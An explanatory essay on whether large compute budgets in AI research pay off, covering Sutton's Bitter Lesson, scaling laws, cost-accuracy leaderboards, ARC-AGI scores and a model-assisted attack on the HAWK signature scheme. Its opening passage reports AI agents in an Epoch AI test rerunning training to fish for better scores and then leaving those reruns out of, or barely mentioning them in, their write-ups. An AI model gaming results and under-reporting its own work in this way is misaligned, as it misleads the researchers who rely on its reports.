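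Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a harder test by Epoch AI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique that would match a recent human one neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved at most 15 percent of the human method's gain after the researchers allowed for its slower training and excluded improvements due to luck. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in their training data did better but still fell short. The results come from one task, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of research.

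When progress stalled, both models repeated training runs almost unchanged and kept the best scores, which can make a useless method appear to work. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention them at all. The researchers found them by reading the transcripts, which record every run an agent starts.

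## Whether more compute is worth its price

Schwartz and colleagues called expensive research valuable but too dominant. Four months before their preprint, the computer scientist Rich Sutton published the best-known argument for the opposite priority, that AI advances mainly by using more computation. Whether a large budget is excessive depends on what it buys, and it buys far more in late 2026 than it did in 2019.

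### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to plan as if the amount of computation were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge of the problem is one of the few ways to improve a program. This helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile computation gets cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes the one built on human knowledge.

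Sutton's first example is chess. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

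If Sutton is right, favouring research that uses little compute could do harm. The method that scores best on a single GPU may be the first to stop improving as compute increases, and reviewers who reward low compute use would steer researchers towards it.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is about which methods to pursue, not how much compute to use for each paper. The curves of accuracy against budget that Schwartz and colleagues asked for would help researchers find the methods Sutton favours, because they show which methods keep improving as the budget grows. Sutton also picks cases in which computation won and doesn't count the compute-heavy methods that failed.

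The falling price of computation, which Sutton emphasizes in "The Bitter Lesson", explains only a small part of the growth in training compute, because that growth far outpaced Moore's Law. Developers also spent much more on computation, and Sutton gives no guidance on when that is better than waiting for prices to fall.

### Predictable returns

Scaling laws provide a more direct argument for large runs. If a language model's loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, then ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11 percent and 1,000 times as much lowers it by 29 percent. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

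Those returns are poor, but a developer can use small models to forecast them with little compute, as the OLMo team did. Most research tests an idea that may not work. A company choosing between a cheap project that will probably fail and an expensive run with a predictable gain may reasonably choose the run.

The forecast covers loss or benchmark accuracy, however, and a developer still has to decide what the improvement is worth.

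### When a small gain is worth a large cost

Diminishing returns don't by themselves make spending wasteful. Suppose each tenfold increase in budget adds two percentage points of accuracy, and each point saves one cent every time someone uses the model.

| Budget | Accuracy | Extra cost of the last two points | Uses needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 80% | – | – |
| $10,000 | 82% | $9,000 | 450,000 |
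| $100,000 | 84% | $90,000 | 4.5 million |
| $1 million | 86% | $900,000 | 45 million |

A laboratory that expects a million uses should stop at $10,000, while a company that expects a billion should pay for every row. More generally, if accuracy rises by b points for each tenfold increase in compute, the best amount of compute is

C* = v × b ÷ (p × 2.3)

where v is the total value of one point, p is the price of a unit of compute, and 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. The best budget is proportional to the value of a point, so a model that people use 1,000 times as often justifies 1,000 times as much compute, even though the gains are only logarithmic. The Google team's defence of architecture search, that many later models share its cost, is a case of the same reasoning.

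The choice of measure also affects how quickly returns seem to diminish. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps without an error 37 percent of the time. Raising per-step accuracy to 99.9 percent, a gain of less than one point, raises that completion rate to 90 percent.

Scores on the ARC-AGI tests show a similar contrast. In the first two versions, a program has to work out the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples. In the third, it has to learn a simple game without instructions. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from July 2026 and GPT-6 from September. Between the two models, scores rose from 97.5 to 98.5 percent on the first version and from 92.5 to 95.0 on the second, but from 7.78 to 99.95 on the third. Someone who looked only at the older tests would have concluded that progress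 had nearly stopped. Part of the increase on the third version came from a change in the test setup, and OpenAI hasn't published the compute behind either model, so these results can't show how much an extra unit of compute raised the scores.

The formula has two weaknesses as a defence of large budgets. First, the price the buyer pays leaves out most of the harm to other people, including emissions. Adding that harm to p lowers the best budget, but only slightly if the harm is small, since a 10 percent higher price lowers it by 9 percent. Second, much of the value of a point in academic competition comes from beating a rival. If two teams each spend ten times as much to gain two points, their ranking stays the same and readers learn little. Large budgets are therefore much harder to justify for winning first place on a leaderboard than for building a model that millions of people use.

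### An attack that cost $100,000

In 2019 and 2020, Schwartz and colleagues expected the largest models to have limited practical use. They described GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, as too large for production, and put the cost of training the language model XLNet at more than $60,000. Companies now sell access to far larger models, which do work that no model on the market could do in 2019.

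Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK. HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. The US standards agency NIST was considering it because it was meant to withstand quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years. The model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that no one had exploited. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage charges.

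The attack halves the effective strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it lowers the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK. But restoring its security means doubling the key size, which removes much of the efficiency that made it attractive. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Human experts could therefore have found it, but had not done so in two years of review.

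Finding such a flaw before governments and companies adopt a standard is probably worth much more than $100,000. The return on the compute is harder to judge, because that figure leaves out people's time and may not cover the full cost of training the model. A companion attack on a weakened form of the AES cipher cost about the same, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Anthropic also reports several more limited results on other ciphers without giving their costs, so $100,000 is not the average price of a discovery.

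### Cost-accuracy frontiers

In one case, using a trained model on a single problem cost $100,000, more than Schwartz and colleagues' figure for training XLNet. A model can now reason for longer, try again or work alongside copies of itself, so its accuracy depends partly on how much the user spends. Reporting a score without that cost therefore has the same defect as reporting one without the tuning budget.

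*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Princeton University, uses AlphaCode to show how badly accuracy alone could mislead. AlphaCode solves competition problems by generating many candidate answers. Its accuracy rose from almost zero with one attempt to over 15 percent with 1,000 and over 30 percent with a million. Anyone willing to pay for enough attempts could top an accuracy-only leaderboard without a new idea.

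They tested published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that come with example tests. They ran each agent five times and compared it with simple baselines that other researchers had neglected. The table shows some of their results.

| Agent | Method | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Starts with a cheap model and moves to dearer ones after a failure | 85.0% | $0.27 |
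| GPT-4 | Makes one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming | Makes up to five attempts with GPT-4, adding randomness | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | Writes down why an attempt failed, then retries | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB | Debugs failed code step by step | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS | Explores many alternative programs | 88.0% | $134.50 |

A cost-accuracy frontier is the set of agents that no other agent beats on both cost and accuracy. LATS is not on it, because it cost 55 times as much as warming and was less accurate. Reflexion is not on it either, because a single attempt by GPT-4 cost less and was more accurate. LDB scored 0.1 points higher than warming but cost 2.6 times as much. That difference in score is much smaller than the variation between runs, so it doesn't justify the extra cost.

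GPT-4's single attempt is not on the frontier, even though nothing cheaper in the table is more accurate. For the same $1.93, a user could send a random 76 percent of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation, and expect a higher accuracy of 91.2 percent. Kapoor and colleagues account for such mixtures by drawing straight lines between the best agents and leaving out anything below the lines.

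This is another case of a weak baseline. The agents' inventors had credited planning, reflection and debugging for gains that simple retries could match. But HumanEval is easy, and Kapoor and colleagues did not rule out that the more complex methods would help on harder programming tasks.

### Leaderboards that include cost

The same group later built a leaderboard that plots accuracy against cost. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000 in total. The most expensive model was on the accuracy-cost frontier for only one benchmark. In 21 of 36 comparisons, setting a model to reason more gave equal or lower accuracy.

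The online version, Princeton University's *HAL*, lists two agents that both scored 9.2 percent on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, though one cost $111.11 to run and the other $1.74. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published computations, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1 percent for $412.42. The later Opus 4.5, running in different software, scored 77.8 percent for $87.16, or 95.5 percent after people corrected the grading. The team has paused adding new models, so these figures are useful for showing how to compare accuracy with cost, but not for choosing a model now.

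*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, gives more recent costs. It reports results at six levels of reasoning effort in two setups. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The provider adapter setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The table shows four of the six levels.

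| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard setup | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Maximum effort scored higher and cost less than no reasoning in both setups, so more computation per move did not raise the total cost on this test. The choice of setup mattered even more. Of all 12 combinations, only maximum and high effort with the adapter were on the frontier of cost and score.

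Such large differences raise the question of which setup is fair. François Chollet, who created the tests, accepts that companies may use their own general-purpose settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. According to its notes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and all 12 of Astra's runs cost more than that.

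Arena (2026) calculates costs from people's everyday use of agents instead of a fixed test. In August its frontier included GPT-5.5, with a net improvement score of 7.73 percent at $0.74 per task, and Claude Opus 5, with 12.19 percent at $1.78 per task. Arena's *Agent categories and cost* explains that it uses price per task because people use agents to do tasks. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive per task if it needs many of them.

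### What the prices leave out

A price per task is useful to a buyer but is a poor measure of the resources used. In an extreme example, ARC Prize paid human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, mostly for their time. It estimates that electricity equivalent to the energy their brains used would cost 0.067 cents.

The price of using an AI model differs from the cost of the resources it uses, partly because of the provider's margin, which may be large or even negative. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80 percent after its release. An outsider can't tell from the price drop whether the model became cheaper to run or OpenAI accepted less profit. Using prices instead of token counts can also change how models rank. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when the researchers counted tokens, but for only one when they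 counted dollars.

Kapoor and colleagues recommended in 2024 that evaluators publish token counts alongside dollar costs, so that readers can recalculate the costs at current prices. They consider dollar costs suitable for choosing a product but not for comparing methods scientifically, because a large company may pay less for the same computation. Token counts can also mislead, because a large model uses more computation per token than a small one.

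None of these leaderboards shows development compute, which was 82 percent of the GPU-hours in the Olmo 3 count. They also leave out the cost of tuning the agent, including its prompts, examples and settings, even though tuning can lower the cost of running it. In one experiment, Kapoor and colleagues searched for settings that kept an agent accurate with shorter prompts. This cut the cost per question by 53 percent with GPT-3.5 and 41 percent with Llama 3, and the savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 questions.

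### Who can take part

Schwartz and colleagues wanted efficiency norms to open research to undergraduates with only a laptop, and two projects suggest that research on a very small budget is possible. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer GPU, with the stated aim of keeping costs low enough for anyone to take part. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program scored 13.33 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles with 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035.

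Case and Danger's score is far below the 95.8 percent that ARC Prize lists for GPT-6.2, but their program was useful. When they combined it with the previous year's winning neural system, the combination scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard. The neural system had scored 24 percent in 2025 at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

Sharing expensive resources is another way to widen access, and it may do more than asking everyone to economise. In 2019, Strubell and colleagues proposed a government-funded computing service for academics. They estimated that the hardware for their grammar project would cost $145,000 to buy, about half the price of renting it on demand, and other projects could use it afterwards. Swiss public institutions have since trained and released Apertus. It is good evidence that public money can produce an open model, but it doesn't show how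 easily a student could get time on a public machine.

The evidence for open weights, trained parameters that anyone can download, is stronger. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) compressed an open model with 176 billion parameters to run on four modest GPUs. In 12 hours without internet access, the system scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. The best contest entry a year earlier had scored less than a third of that. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent on the private puzzles, with a top score of 91.25 percent, and that all the winning solutions are open source and can run offline.

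Those 48 GPU-hours exclude training the original model and the further training Frieder used to adapt it. Open weights also don't help much with research on how to train a large model from scratch, and they don't reveal how many trials its developers ran. Researchers must still pay for evaluation, too. Even with free credits from OpenAI, Kapoor and colleagues skipped one test of Claude Opus 4.1 because it would have cost about $20,000, half as much as all their other runs combined.

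There is little direct evidence on whether efficiency norms widen access. Accepted and rejected ICLR papers used overlapping numbers of GPUs, which suggests that a small budget doesn't by itself rule out publication. But this comparison doesn't count people who never started a project because they lacked hardware.

The ARC contest combines both approaches. Its organisers strictly limit hardware and running time, so entrants have to make their systems efficient, but they can build on the powerful open models. In 2025, 1,455 teams took part under similar limits, and the best score was only 24 percent.
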